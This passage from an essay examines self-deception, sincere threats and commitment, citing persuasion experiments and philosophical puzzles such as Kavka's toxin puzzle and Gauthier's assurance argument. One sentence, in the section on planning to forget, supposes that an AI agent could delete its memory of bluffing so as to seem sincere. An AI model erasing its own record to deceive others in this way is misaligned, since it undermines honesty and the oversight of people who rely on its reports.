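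Trivers does not always claim that the mind keeps the truth; in the book he says it may keep no true version at all if it acts quickly enough. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser (2017), in *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?*, gives this difference more weight. He thinks Trivers' account covers only some cases, and proposes formulas for working out which attitude to the truth would serve someone best, given how a false belief affects both the believer and other people. He pays particular attention to conflicted self-deception, in which a person still has some grip on the truth, as an alternative to self-delusion, in which the person has lost it.

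The threat game can illustrate the choice, using numbers that are not Funkhouser's. Suppose a deluded mother has persuaded herself that the beach will be cold and crowded, and no part of her knows better. She shows a tell only 10% of the time, but if her threat fails she turns round, because she sees little to lose. She averages 9, like any other committed threatener. A conflicted mother half knows that the beach will be lovely. She shows a tell a little more often, but she drives on if her threat fails. If she shows a tell 15% of the time, she averages 9.1, which is better than the deluded mother. At 20% she averages 8.8, which is worse. The two mothers do equally well when the conflicted mother shows a tell one time in six.

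Delusion would thus give a threatener something like the commitment that Schelling wanted, though she would sometimes carry out the threat. This depends on what she is deluded about. A mother who underrates the beach has a reason to turn round when the boy hits his sister, but one who is wrong only about her own resolve has no such reason, like Schelling's buyer who merely felt resolved.

### The objections of 2011

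Von Hippel and Trivers' article appeared with commentaries by other researchers. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that the theory treats self-deception as a way to improve a performance and ignores the moral discomfort of lying. They ask why, if a smooth performance is so valuable, we are not all psychopaths, who can lie smoothly without believing their lies.

They suggest that people deceive themselves to keep thinking well of themselves. They quote a joke that the Victorian prime minister William Gladstone, like every politician, had a card up his sleeve, but believed the Lord had put it there. Such a man can deceive others with a clear conscience, and if he also becomes more convincing, that is a side benefit. A mother might likewise believe her threat because she dislikes lying to her children, whether or not they find her more convincing.

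McKay and colleagues also question whether even the self-deceiver will believe his own message. They call attempts to convince oneself "self-signalling", and they divide the mind into a part that sends messages and a part that receives them. The two parts cannot share information directly, so the receiver learns what the sender knows only from what the person says and does. Like any sensible listener, the receiver may suspect a motive and discount the message.

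Such attempts can continue even if they never work. Someone who tells himself every morning that he is confident may not believe it, but stopping would look like an admission that he is not. The receiver would believe that admission, because people have no obvious ulterior motive for admitting weakness. For the same reason, the mother might keep telling herself on the way to the beach that she really means it this time, without becoming any more convinced.

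Self-deception and persuasion can therefore occur separately. Some people have crushing doubts and still manage to look confident. Others convince themselves but nobody else, like the character in *Hamlet* who protests too much. McKay and colleagues compare this to animal signals, where a receiver discounts a signal that inferior senders can copy perfectly. The boys in the threat game likewise discount a calm appearance once too many bluffers have learned to look calm.

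Other commentators asked why the theory needs self-deception, since plain error would work as well. Someone who is mistaken shows no sign of lying, because he isn't lying. He needs no hidden copy of the truth and no mechanism for hiding it. An animal that overrates its strength through bad luck or poor memory looks just as confident as one that unconsciously knows its real strength. If being bolder is an advantage, the same critics added, a mind could become readier to act and keep its estimates accurate. The mother, for example, could become disposed to turn round when provoked, with no false belief about the beach or about herself. She would then be committed to her threat, and so sincere in making it.

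*Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers's (2011) reply to commentaries on their theory, sorts the commentaries into ten questions. These include whether the mind must hold both a true and a false version, whether self-deception serves people's private goals, how well people detect deception, and whether ordinary mental processes could explain what looks like motivated error. Von Hippel and Trivers conclude that none of the ten requires a major change to the theory.

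Trivers answers some of these points more fully in the book. On private goals, he grants that self-deception can make people feel better, but says there is "not much" truth in this as an explanation. Even if happier people survive and reproduce more successfully, he sees no reason for evolution to regulate happiness through something as harmful as false belief. This answers people who think we deceive ourselves to feel cheerful better than it answers McKay and colleagues, who are talking about guilt. A deceiver has a reason to avoid guilt if it would stop him deceiving or show in his face.

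Trivers could distinguish self-deception from plain error by saying that chance mistakes should fall in both directions, whereas the ones he describes tend to flatter the person making them. He cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their profession. That suggests a bias, but it does not show that the professors also hold a more accurate estimate somewhere in their minds, or that the bias exists to fool their colleagues. Trivers also allows that the mind may never store the truth, and in that case a self-deceiver is hard to distinguish from someone who is mistaken in a convenient way.

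The dispute matters less to the boy than to a psychologist, because on each account his mother is sincere and may still drive on. But every theory that self-deception helps people deceive others assumes that the boy finds a sincere mother more convincing than a bluffing one. McKay and colleagues observed in 2011 that this assumption had received surprisingly little empirical attention, and called it interesting but almost entirely speculative.

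## Experiments on whether believing a claim makes it more persuasive

McKay and colleagues had reason to complain in 2011 about the lack of evidence. Several groups have since tried to provide it, mostly by paying people to argue for a position and asking them privately what they believe.

The hypothesis has two steps. People who expect to persuade others first shift their own beliefs towards what they want to say (self-persuasion), and the shifted belief then makes them more convincing. An experiment can confirm the first step and leave the second open, since people may persuade themselves without becoming more convincing to anyone else. The second step should matter more to the mother in the car, because how easily she comes to believe that she will turn round makes little difference if her son can't tell sincerity from bluffing.

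### Convincing oneself

In one of the first experiments, reported in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to argue for a particular view. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people took part online, and each wrote a speech presenting a fictional man named Mark as either likable or unlikable, for a bonus that depended on how effective the speech was. They learned about Mark from short videos of him behaving well or badly, and could stop watching at any time. People who had to make him likable stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first. Smith and colleagues report that this biased viewing led people to believe what they had set out to argue.

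In Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), 288 people took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four at a Munich laboratory. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 in interviews by convincing other participants, who acted as "employers", that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the interviews. Everyone privately stated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. They were paid under a rule that made the honest answer the most profitable, so their answers are harder to dismiss as boasting.

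People who expected an interview put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others at 57.8%. Half of each group must be in the top two, so the right average is 50%. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant without one person in the comparison group who gave a figure of 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the result probably doesn't depend on that one person.

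Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 Americans an online general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to persuade strangers that they had scored well before trying to estimate their score accurately, and the other half did these tasks in the reverse order. Those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates, although the two groups had scored about the same. Their beliefs may have changed while they were writing, so this is weaker evidence that people prepare for persuasion by changing what they believe.

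Both groups underestimated their scores, by 0.60 questions if they had written the essay first and by 1.42 if they had not, so writing the essay first made people's guesses slightly more accurate. Both groups overestimated their rank, and those who wrote the essay first overestimated it more. In a second study, with 100 Australian students, those who wrote the essay first overestimated their scores by 1.26 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.56.

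Some participants could also check ten of their own answers. People who were about to write an essay had got about 80% of the questions they picked right, compared with 67% for people who were about to estimate their score. The essay writers favored questions they had got right only in the Australian laboratory, a pattern that resembles the biased viewing in the Mark experiment. In the online study, their sample matched their overall score almost exactly, while the people trying to be accurate chose unusual questions, presumably the ones they were unsure about.

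### Debaters who draw a side

People usually argue for political positions they already believe, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organizers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Teams had 15 minutes to prepare, and the researchers questioned them just before they spoke.

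In one round, the motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. The debaters were offered money to judge correctly whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Across all the motions, debaters were more inclined to believe factual claims that helped their side. They were also more confident that teams on their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Before the debate, though, the two sides gave almost the same amounts to charities connected with the motion. Offering €50 instead of €5 for accuracy had no clear effect on the debaters' beliefs.

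| Study | Participants | Shift in private belief | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | 688, in two laboratory experiments | 4.2 and 6.4 percentage points | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | 600, online | 0.65 questions | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | 7.2 points on facts, 5.9 on their side's chances | 0.26 and 0.23 |

These effects are modest. Schwardmann and colleagues report an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations in the earlier laboratory studies, which include mock trials and paid financial advice. That is almost five times the average across their own three measures. They suspect that laboratory researchers choose topics likely to show the effect and that journals prefer large results. They knew of only one earlier experiment, a bargaining study, that anyone had replicated exactly, and the effect was about half as large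 in the replication.

It is also unclear whether people convince themselves in order to persuade. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in beliefs about facts and 44% of the shift in confidence. Someone who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side may forget that he hasn't looked very hard for arguments on the other. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that the concept of self-deception is misleading because no part of us is deliberately fooling another. This is a serious objection to Trivers's account of why self-deception evolved, but it doesn't matter to a threatener who wants to be sincere, as long as she ends up believing her threat.

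### Forgetting in front of important people

Memory experiments look for the hidden truth that Trivers expects a self-deceiver to retain. Lu (2012), in *Self-Deception*, proposed testing a deceiver's memory twice, first in front of the person he wants to deceive and again after the deception has succeeded. Lu counts it as self-deception if the deceiver forgets something in the first test but remembers it in the second. The test depends on the deceiver honestly trying to remember the first time, because someone who deliberately withheld what he remembered would produce the same pattern.

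Lu and Chang (2014), in *Deceiving yourself to better deceive high-status compared to equal-status others*, conclude that people are more likely to deceive themselves when trying to deceive someone of high status than someone of equal status. They suggest that this is because a listener's status signals how likely the listener is to detect the deception.

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, people deceiving a high-status listener recalled fewer of the words they had to conceal than people deceiving a low-status one, but about as many of the other words. This gives some reason to doubt the alternative explanation that people forget because an important listener makes them nervous, since nervousness should have affected recall of both kinds of words. These experiments test what deceivers remember, so even if Lu and Chang are right, they don't show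 whether high-status listeners were easier to fool.

### Convincing someone else

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for an effect on listeners in university tutorials. They asked 73 first-year students in London, most of whom had only just met, to predict their own and their classmates' grades for the next assignment, and paid £1 for each correct prediction. Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves and to underrate those who underrated themselves. After allowing for the actual results, the correlation between students' self-ratings and their classmates' ratings of them was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. The higher correlation means that one set of ratings accounts for about 18% of the remaining variation in the other.

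However, the students and their classmates had attended the same tutorial. A student who spoke well there but then wrote a poor essay would have looked promising to himself and to everyone else, even if his opinion of himself had no influence on theirs.

The Mark experiment has a related weakness. Smith and colleagues found that people who had convinced themselves were more persuasive. But people who had watched mainly flattering videos had more flattering things to write about, so they might have written more persuasive speeches even if they had thought Mark was a fraud.

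Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with this problem by making confidence depend partly on chance. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from a virtual urn. For contestants in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for the others it held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but it was misleading a quarter of the time. Two people with equally good scores could go into their interviews with different levels of confidence purely because of the draw.

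The contestants then sat opposite the employers and stated, in one sentence, the percentage chance that they were in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestants' faces before estimating the same chance, with money at stake. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the effect could be quite small.

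Some of this effect came from confident people claiming more, but it was still 0.29 when Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for contestants' claims. So if two people say 80%, but one believes it and the other privately thinks 60%, employers should rate the believer about 6 points higher. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing a believer with a bluffer. However, contestants chose their own claims, and people who exaggerate may differ in other ways from people who don't.

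An increase of 6 percentage points would be enough to stop a boy from hitting his sister if he would otherwise put the chance that his mother will turn round at 46%, but not if he would otherwise put it at 35%.

The evidence from essays is weaker. In the online study by Soldà and colleagues, readers guessed that people who wrote the essay first had scored 22.4 on average, compared with 21.8 for the others, but the readers did not find those essays noticeably more convincing. For participants who had chosen which answers to check, Soldà and colleagues calculate that each extra question a writer believed he had got right raised the readers' guesses by about 0.63. This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks affected readers only through the writer's confidence, which may be wrong, because someone who has just given a sober estimate of his score may write a more modest essay to be consistent.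 In the abstract of the published version, Soldà and colleagues call the result "suggestive evidence".

Debating allows another comparison, because sides are drawn at random and only some speakers believe the side they argue. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs before the tournament happened to match the side they drew, but the association was very small and only marginally significant. However, adjudicators may be a poor test of whether sincerity persuades. Their job is to judge how well a speaker argues, and they know that sides are random, so his sincerity is no evidence about the motion. They also know that debaters come to believe their own case, and can allow for it. When the researchers asked them to predict how far this self-persuasion would shift debaters' confidence, their average answer was 7.7 points, and the actual shift was 7.2.

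Researchers disagree about how much we know. Von Hippel told Scientific American that self-deception is "a tool that works", and that people who need to convince others should start with themselves. Schwardmann, who was more cautious, said in a Carnegie Mellon University article about the debating study that he still wanted to find out whether greater confidence in a position helps to persuade others.

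### How well people detect lies

If listeners rarely notice lies, a liar has little to gain by becoming sincere. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 judges tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

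Liars therefore already passed for honest 53% of the time. If self-deception made them look exactly like people telling the truth, the rate would rise to 61%.

We can put these figures into the threat game in place of the invented ones. A bluffer who looks honest 53% of the time gets an average of

0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 4 = 7.18,

provided that the boy holds back when she looks honest and hits when she does not. If she believes her threat, she gets

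0.61 × 10 + 0.39 × 4 = 7.66.

The gain is about half a point, compared with 1.8 points when bluffers showed a tell 40% of the time and sincere mothers 10%.

Often there is no gain at all, because the boy has no reason to go by her manner. Write *q* for the share of mothers who would turn round. An honest look makes him put the chance of punishment at one half or more only if

0.61*q* ≥ 0.53(1 − *q*),

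that is, if *q* is at least 46.5%. If *q* is above about 54.7%, he should behave even when his mother looks shifty. Her manner therefore matters only between these two figures. With the invented tells, it mattered anywhere between 40% and 80%.

One reply is that laboratory lies are too easy to tell, because the liar usually has little to lose and the listener is a stranger who often cannot ask questions. Schwardmann and van der Weele suggest that people may be better at detecting lies outside the laboratory, where we try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers. This seems plausible, but Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed. If that applies to honest people too, a mother who desperately wants her son to believe her may look like a liar whether or not she means it.

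Schwardmann and van der Weele also tried to test how more alert listeners would respond. In a third of their sessions, the employers first spent three minutes reading about how to spot lies. If sincerity persuades because it removes signs of lying, contestants' private confidence should have mattered more to these employers. But very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, which left too little random variation in confidence to test this, so the finding that confidence had no effect on these employers is inconclusive.

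Familiarity may help listeners more than a tutorial does. Lamba and Nityananda repeated their exercise about six weeks later, when the students knew one another better. The typical error in classmates' predictions fell from 1.9 grades to 1.3. But classmates still overrated the students who overrated themselves, and the correlation between the two was, if anything, slightly higher. The students had learned more about one another's work, which is different from learning to recognize when a particular person is lying.

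Von Hippel and Trivers argue that confidence has social advantages apart from any particular lie, and they list these separately from the avoidance of tells. On this view, a listener finds confident people more convincing, whether or not he can detect signs of lying. The essay experiment fits this view best, since the readers never saw or heard the writers. But a bluffer can also write a confident essay or claim a higher percentage. Believing the claim helps her only if it makes her sound confident in ways she couldn't manage, or wouldn't think of, while pretending.

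### From test scores to threats

All these experiments concern facts, abilities or other people's characters. A contestant's test score is fixed before he tries to persuade anyone, and nobody asks him to act on it afterwards. None of the experiments used a threat or a promise, and none checked whether people who had convinced themselves of an intention later acted on it.

Soldà and colleagues describe an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues that comes closest to testing a threat. People were more likely to overstate their strength when doing so could deter an opponent from entering a contest, and they may not have been fully aware that they were exaggerating. This resembles Trivers's example of two animals before a fight. It differs from the mother's threat because the boy doubts only her willingness to carry it out, not her strength.

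Self-persuasion could plausibly work for threats too. A mother who threatens to turn the car round might dwell on the one drive when she did and forget the others, much as the Australian students checked the answers they had probably got right. Such a belief might last long enough to be useful, since most of the shift in beliefs about facts among the online debaters was still there the next day.

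Repeated challenges would probably weaken a person's belief in their own threat. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who could see the answers to one test later overestimated how they would do without them. Those most prone to self-deception predicted a score of 6.58 on the second test and got 4.84. By the fourth test they predicted 5.74 and got 5.11, a difference small enough to be chance. A mother whose son has called her bluff on three drives may likewise find it harder to believe her own threat on the fourth.

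A listener may not have the same reason to believe a sincere threat as to believe a confident contestant. In the Munich experiment, more confident people had tended to do better on the test, so employers had some reason to treat confidence as evidence of performance. The boy has a similar reason only if mothers who mean their threats carry them out more often than mothers who don't. To find out, an experimenter would have to record what people making threats privately expected to do, let someone challenge them, and see what they did.

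## Whether one can decide to believe or intend one's own threat

The students and debaters who talked themselves into a view mostly did so without meaning to, but a mother who knows the theory might want to do it on purpose. She knows she would drive on if her son hit his sister, sees that it would help to believe otherwise, and has perhaps ten minutes before the fighting starts. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can do this on purpose, and whether it is any easier to form an intention than a belief.

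### Believing at will

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that nobody can acquire a belief just by choosing to. We can't blush at will either, but that is because of how our bodies happen to work. According to *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002), Williams thought the limit on belief followed from the concept of belief itself, because beliefs aim at truth.

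If the mother could believe at will that she will turn the car round, she could acquire this belief whether or not it was true, and she would know that she could. But to believe something is to take it to be true. She would have to think "I will turn round" and also "I think so only because I chose to, and I would think so even if it were false." The second thought takes away her grounds for the first. She could avoid this conflict if she never noticed that she had chosen the belief. Williams replied that she could not then know that she had the power to choose beliefs, and he thought that anyone with this power would have to know about it.

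Many philosophers doubt that this is a proof. Someone might choose a belief, forget having done so, and learn later from a friend that she can choose her beliefs. Or she might choose a belief and then come across good evidence for it. It is harder to deny the narrower claim that nobody who is fully aware of what she is doing can hold a belief while thinking that nothing supports it except her wish to hold it. That is enough to prevent the mother from choosing her belief, because she has just explained to herself why it would be useful and has no other grounds for it.

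### Planning to forget

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that if you can't believe something while also believing that you hold the belief because you decided to, then a plan to believe it has to include forgetting the plan. Elster was following Blaise Pascal, who advised unbelievers wanting faith to behave like the faithful, taking holy water and having masses said, until faith came. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier also accepts that he cannot simply decide to believe something the evidence does not support, but thinks he can sometimes bring the belief about indirectly.

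Forgetting on command is no easier than believing on command, since trying to forget something keeps it in mind. But forgetting may not always be necessary. A man who first went to church to please his wife may remember this and say that it was how he came to see the truth. He has lost only his opinion that the evidence was poor.

How much the mother has to forget depends on her method. Dwelling on the one drive when she did turn round works only if she forgets how she picked her evidence. Even then, it changes only what she expects of herself, and she still wants to swim.

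A parent who threatens to turn the car round could come to believe her threat by forming a habit. If she turned the car round over small offences for a month, she would expect to do it again, and she would probably be right. Remembering that she had planned this wouldn't undermine her belief, because her past behaviour would be genuine evidence.

The company people keep can also change their habits and values, not just their beliefs. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) describes a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits and values. A mother who spent the spring among very strict parents might come to care more about being obeyed than about the beach.

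Selective evidence therefore leads the mother to deceive herself about her threat, while habit and company can give her a real commitment, which she then believes in because it exists. Habit and company take weeks to work. People are also slow to forget that they were bluffing, though an AI agent that can delete that memory may forget instantly.

### The toxin puzzle

The mother seems to have a way round Williams's argument. Unlike Pascal's unbeliever, who cannot make it true that God exists, she can make it true that she will turn round. If she firmly decides to, she will have good grounds for believing that she will, and she won't need to forget anything. So perhaps she should form an intention instead of trying to change her beliefs directly.

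*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to think deciding to intend something is harder than it sounds. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and you will be paid tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

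If you plan to take the million and leave the toxin alone, you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. So perhaps you will have to drink it, and a day's illness seems worth the million. But by 10 a.m. the money will either be in your account or not, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. You could try to form the intention tonight and change your mind tomorrow, but if you already plan to change your mind, you do not intend to drink the toxin.

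Your son, a Pentagon strategist, makes suggestions that could have come from Schelling. You could arrange that if you don't drink the toxin, a hitman will kill you, or a contract will give everything you own to your least favorite political party. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms rule out such incentives, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the toxin.

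Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act based on your reasons for acting, not an order you can give yourself. You have strong reasons to intend to drink the toxin but none to drink it. He writes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

The mother has the same problem if her son can read her as well as the scanner could. Intending to turn round would gain her 6 points, because the boy would then behave. But those points are irrelevant to what she should do after a blow, because she has already lost them by then.

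If you succeed in intending to drink the toxin, you face the vial the next day, whereas a mother who succeeds in intending to turn round will probably never have to do it. People seem to form intentions more readily when they don't expect to act on them, but this may be because they don't think about them very hard. If the mother pictures the blow, the exit from the motorway and the towels in the back of the car, she is likely to find it as hard to form her intention as you do at midnight.

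### The right intention and the wrong act

Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence led him to the toxin puzzle. In his 1978 paper, he imagines a nation convinced that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack by its rival. It can't rely on bluffing, because the rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. It also knows that if the rival attacked anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

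Three paradoxes follow. The nation's leaders would be right to form an intention that they would be wrong to carry out. But if they are rational and good, they cannot form it, because they see conclusive reasons against the act. And since so much depends on having the intention, they might be right to turn themselves into worse people who could have it.

Kavka explains the conflict by saying that a deliberate intention is both the end of one act, forming the intention, and the start of another, carrying it out. Normally the same considerations favor both acts. In deterrence, forming the intention is likely to prevent a war, but carrying it out can only kill more people.

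The leaders could try bluffing. Kavka grants that bluffing will usually be promising and that few real situations fit his description. This seems right for individuals, since the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies recognized fewer than half of the lies they heard. Bluffing is harder for a government because many officials would have to keep the secret. Kavka adds that leaders can bluff until they become the sort of people who mean the threat.

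To become someone who would want to retaliate, Kavka's leader would have to start a process that he expected to change his values, such as re-education. Kavka likens this to handing over control of the decision. Schelling's threatener can hand it to a vengeful agent, and other strategists have imagined a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka's leader hands it to his own future self. If the process works, he will retaliate because he wants to, and his rival has good reason to take his threat seriously.

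Kavka compares three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds in corrupting himself, and a third sincerely tries but fails because he is too decent. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the third most, though his efforts did not make his threat real.

Kavka's argument leaves a gap that matters for threats, because he allows that some exceptional people may be able to give themselves a disposition to act merely by pledging to act. He denies that this would be a rational intention, since it would go against their own view of the reasons. But if the mother is one of these people, she is committed, and it makes no difference to the boy in the back seat whether her disposition is rational. Kavka has shown why clear-headed people should find it hard to bind themselves by resolve alone, but he hasn't shown that nobody can.

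### Gauthier's case for drinking the toxin

Kavka assumes that you should decide whether to drink the toxin by looking at what will happen from then on. Gauthier rejects this. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes Gauthier's original position, which starts from cases where you benefit from intending an act but not from performing it. Since the intention benefits you, it is rational to form it, and if it is rational to form it, it is rational to carry it out. On this view, a nation that was rational to threaten retaliation would be rational to retaliate, even though retaliating would by then gain it nothing.

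Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He thought it sad, but not contradictory, that the right act might cause the wrong one. He also thought the puzzle had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy.

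In a footnote, Lewis raises a better argument for Gauthier's side. You can't implant an intention in yourself just by saying "I shall" in the right tone of voice. You have to implant something that will move you to act, which will be a desire. Carrying out the threat then satisfies one of your desires, so it is rational after all. Lewis answers that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it serves one stray desire at the expense of the rest. But a mother with an implanted desire to turn round will do so if the desire is strong enough, and this matters more to the boy than whether she is rational.

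By 1994, Gauthier was basing his case on assurances, where it is more attractive. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but one farmer's crops ripen first. In Gauthier's figures for a similar example, this farmer gets 5 if neither helps, 8 if he receives help and returns it, and 10 if he receives help and doesn't return it. He is about to retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation. If he always does whatever is best from that moment on, he will take the help and leave. His neighbor knows this and doesn't help, so the farmer gets 5. Gauthier thinks this way of deciding cannot be the rational one, because the farmer could have had 8.

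He would therefore drink the toxin. He asks his critics to imagine spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in the mouth to deliver the toxin in the morning. He thinks they would accept this for a million dollars if it would convince the billionaire. He concludes that simply deciding to drink must be better still, since it would earn the same million without the miserable night. The obvious reply is that the straps would work even on someone who had not managed to decide.

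### Why threats are different

Gauthier thinks we should keep a commitment only when keeping it leaves us better off than if we had never made it. When he applied this test to threats, he had to give up part of his earlier view. His example is a farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless his neighbor keeps helping to maintain it, but the mother's payoffs show the same thing.

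| Commitment | If you keep it | If you had never made it | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a neighbor's help | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | No money, no illness | Yes |
| Turning the car round | 0 | 4 | No |

The farmer has to return his neighbor's help only after his assurance has secured it, whereas the mother has to turn round only if her threat has failed. She learns from that failure that making the threat was a mistake, much as Schelling's resolved buyer learns from the seller's refusal that his confidence was misplaced. Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to carry out a single threat, and that a rational person who understands this cannot sincerely make one. He now agrees with Lewis about the act but not about the intention, which Lewis thinks it can be rational to form.

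The test turns out to be too strict even for assurances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning the help will bring the farmer 0 instead of 8. On average he gets

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4,

which still beats 5, so he would like to promise his help unconditionally. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than never having made it, and by Gauthier's test he should break it. All he can sincerely offer is to help if his luck is good. The neighbor gets 10 when the farmer returns his help and 0 when he doesn't, so this offer is worth 8 to him on average. He gets 9 by working alone, and he declines.

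Gauthier tries to solve this by judging whole policies instead of single commitments, and this brings back some threats. Suppose the mother makes her threat on ten drives and means it each time, and it works on eight of them. If she turns round on the other two, she gets

8 × 10 + 2 × 0 = 80,

compared with 40 if she had kept quiet on all ten. Even when she is driving home with a furious family, she is better off than she would have been without the policy. With these payoffs the policy beats silence as long as the threat works more than 40% of the time. This is not an argument about reputation, because Gauthier applies it even when carrying out this particular threat will not pay for itself later.

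He makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats. A rational person can't sincerely include a threat in a policy if they would lose more by carrying it out than they could ever gain from the policy. That seems to rule out the nuclear threats that started the debate.

The trouble with the policy argument is that the mother could get 88 by driving on after both failures. Gauthier would answer that a mother who planned to do this never sincerely had the policy, and that her son, if he could tell, would not have behaved on the other eight drives. This is true, but it only explains why she should want to be someone who turns round. Kavka and Lewis seem right that wanting to be such a person is different from having a reason to turn round once the boy has hit his sister.

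Still, for the boy it matters less whether Gauthier is right than whether his mother thinks he is. If she decides by Gauthier's rule, she will turn round, even if the rule is a philosophical mistake. Her belief about what is rational binds her as the belief in an unbreakable oath binds a member of Schelling's cult. Her belief is about how to decide, and the boy has given her no reason to change it.

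Gauthier discusses an objector who thinks it is irrational for the farmer to return his neighbor's help, but rational for him to convince himself otherwise. According to the objector, the farmer would do best to hold this false belief while giving his assurance and lose it in time to leave for Florida without helping in return. But the objector admits that the farmer can't arrange this, and that if he could, the neighbor might realize it and not trust him.

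### The armed robber

Gauthier says that this objector might be Derek Parfit. In "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a passage in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that a robber has broken into his house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber has a reason to kill everyone who could identify him. Parfit drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. No threat can now make Parfit open the safe, so the robber's best choice is to leave before the police arrive.

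The drug changes what Parfit would do, so it doesn't matter what he believes about himself or whether he remembers why he took it. A sober father might sincerely believe that he would never open the safe, yet open it as soon as the robber pointed the gun at a child. The drugged father will pass any test the robber gives him until the drug wears off. But the robber must see and understand the change, and the father might hurt the children himself before he recovers.

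Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Lewis has a similar view of deterrence, but about forming an intention rather than taking a drug.

In Parfit's example, a drug helps someone resist a threat, but a drug could also help someone make one. If the mother could take a pill that took 5 points off any beach visit for an hour, a peaceful day there would fall from 10 to 5 and a day there after a fight from 4 to −1, while going home would still be worth 0. She would then drive on if the boy behaved and go home if he didn't, as she threatened.

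A change of mind supports a threat only if it makes punishing attractive after a challenge and leaves it unattractive otherwise. If the pill takes off less than 4 points, she will still drive on after a blow. If it takes off more than 10, she will go home even if the children behave, so the boy gains nothing by doing so.

### Whether believing it can make her do it

The pill changes what the mother wants. It would be more convenient if believing "I will turn round" were enough to make her do it.

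The philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), explains how this could happen. He thinks that people have a standing wish to know and understand what they are doing. For example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember where he is going will stop until he remembers. This wish gives someone who expects to do a thing a motive to do it, so that she continues to make sense to herself. Velleman regards an intention as an expectation of this kind, which comes true partly because the person holds it. His theory also offers a reply to Williams, since the mother would not need prior evidence for a belief that helps to make itself true.

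Her wish to make sense to herself doesn't depend on what the boy does, so it remains after he hits his sister. But it has to outweigh the 4 points she gains by driving on, and she can satisfy it more easily by predicting that she will drive on, which makes sense because she has been looking forward to the beach all week. Velleman's motive is better suited to settling a choice between things a person already has some inclination to do. It might be enough if she hardly cared about the beach, if her anger had changed what she wants, or if she had only two seconds to take the exit and no time to revise her plans. Otherwise her threat remains self-deceived.

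A dislike of looking inconsistent may be stronger. The mother has said in front of both children that she will turn round, and she will look foolish if she doesn't. This embarrassment arises only if someone calls her bluff, so she still has a reason to avoid it after the threat has failed. If avoiding it is worth more than 4 points to her, she is committed.

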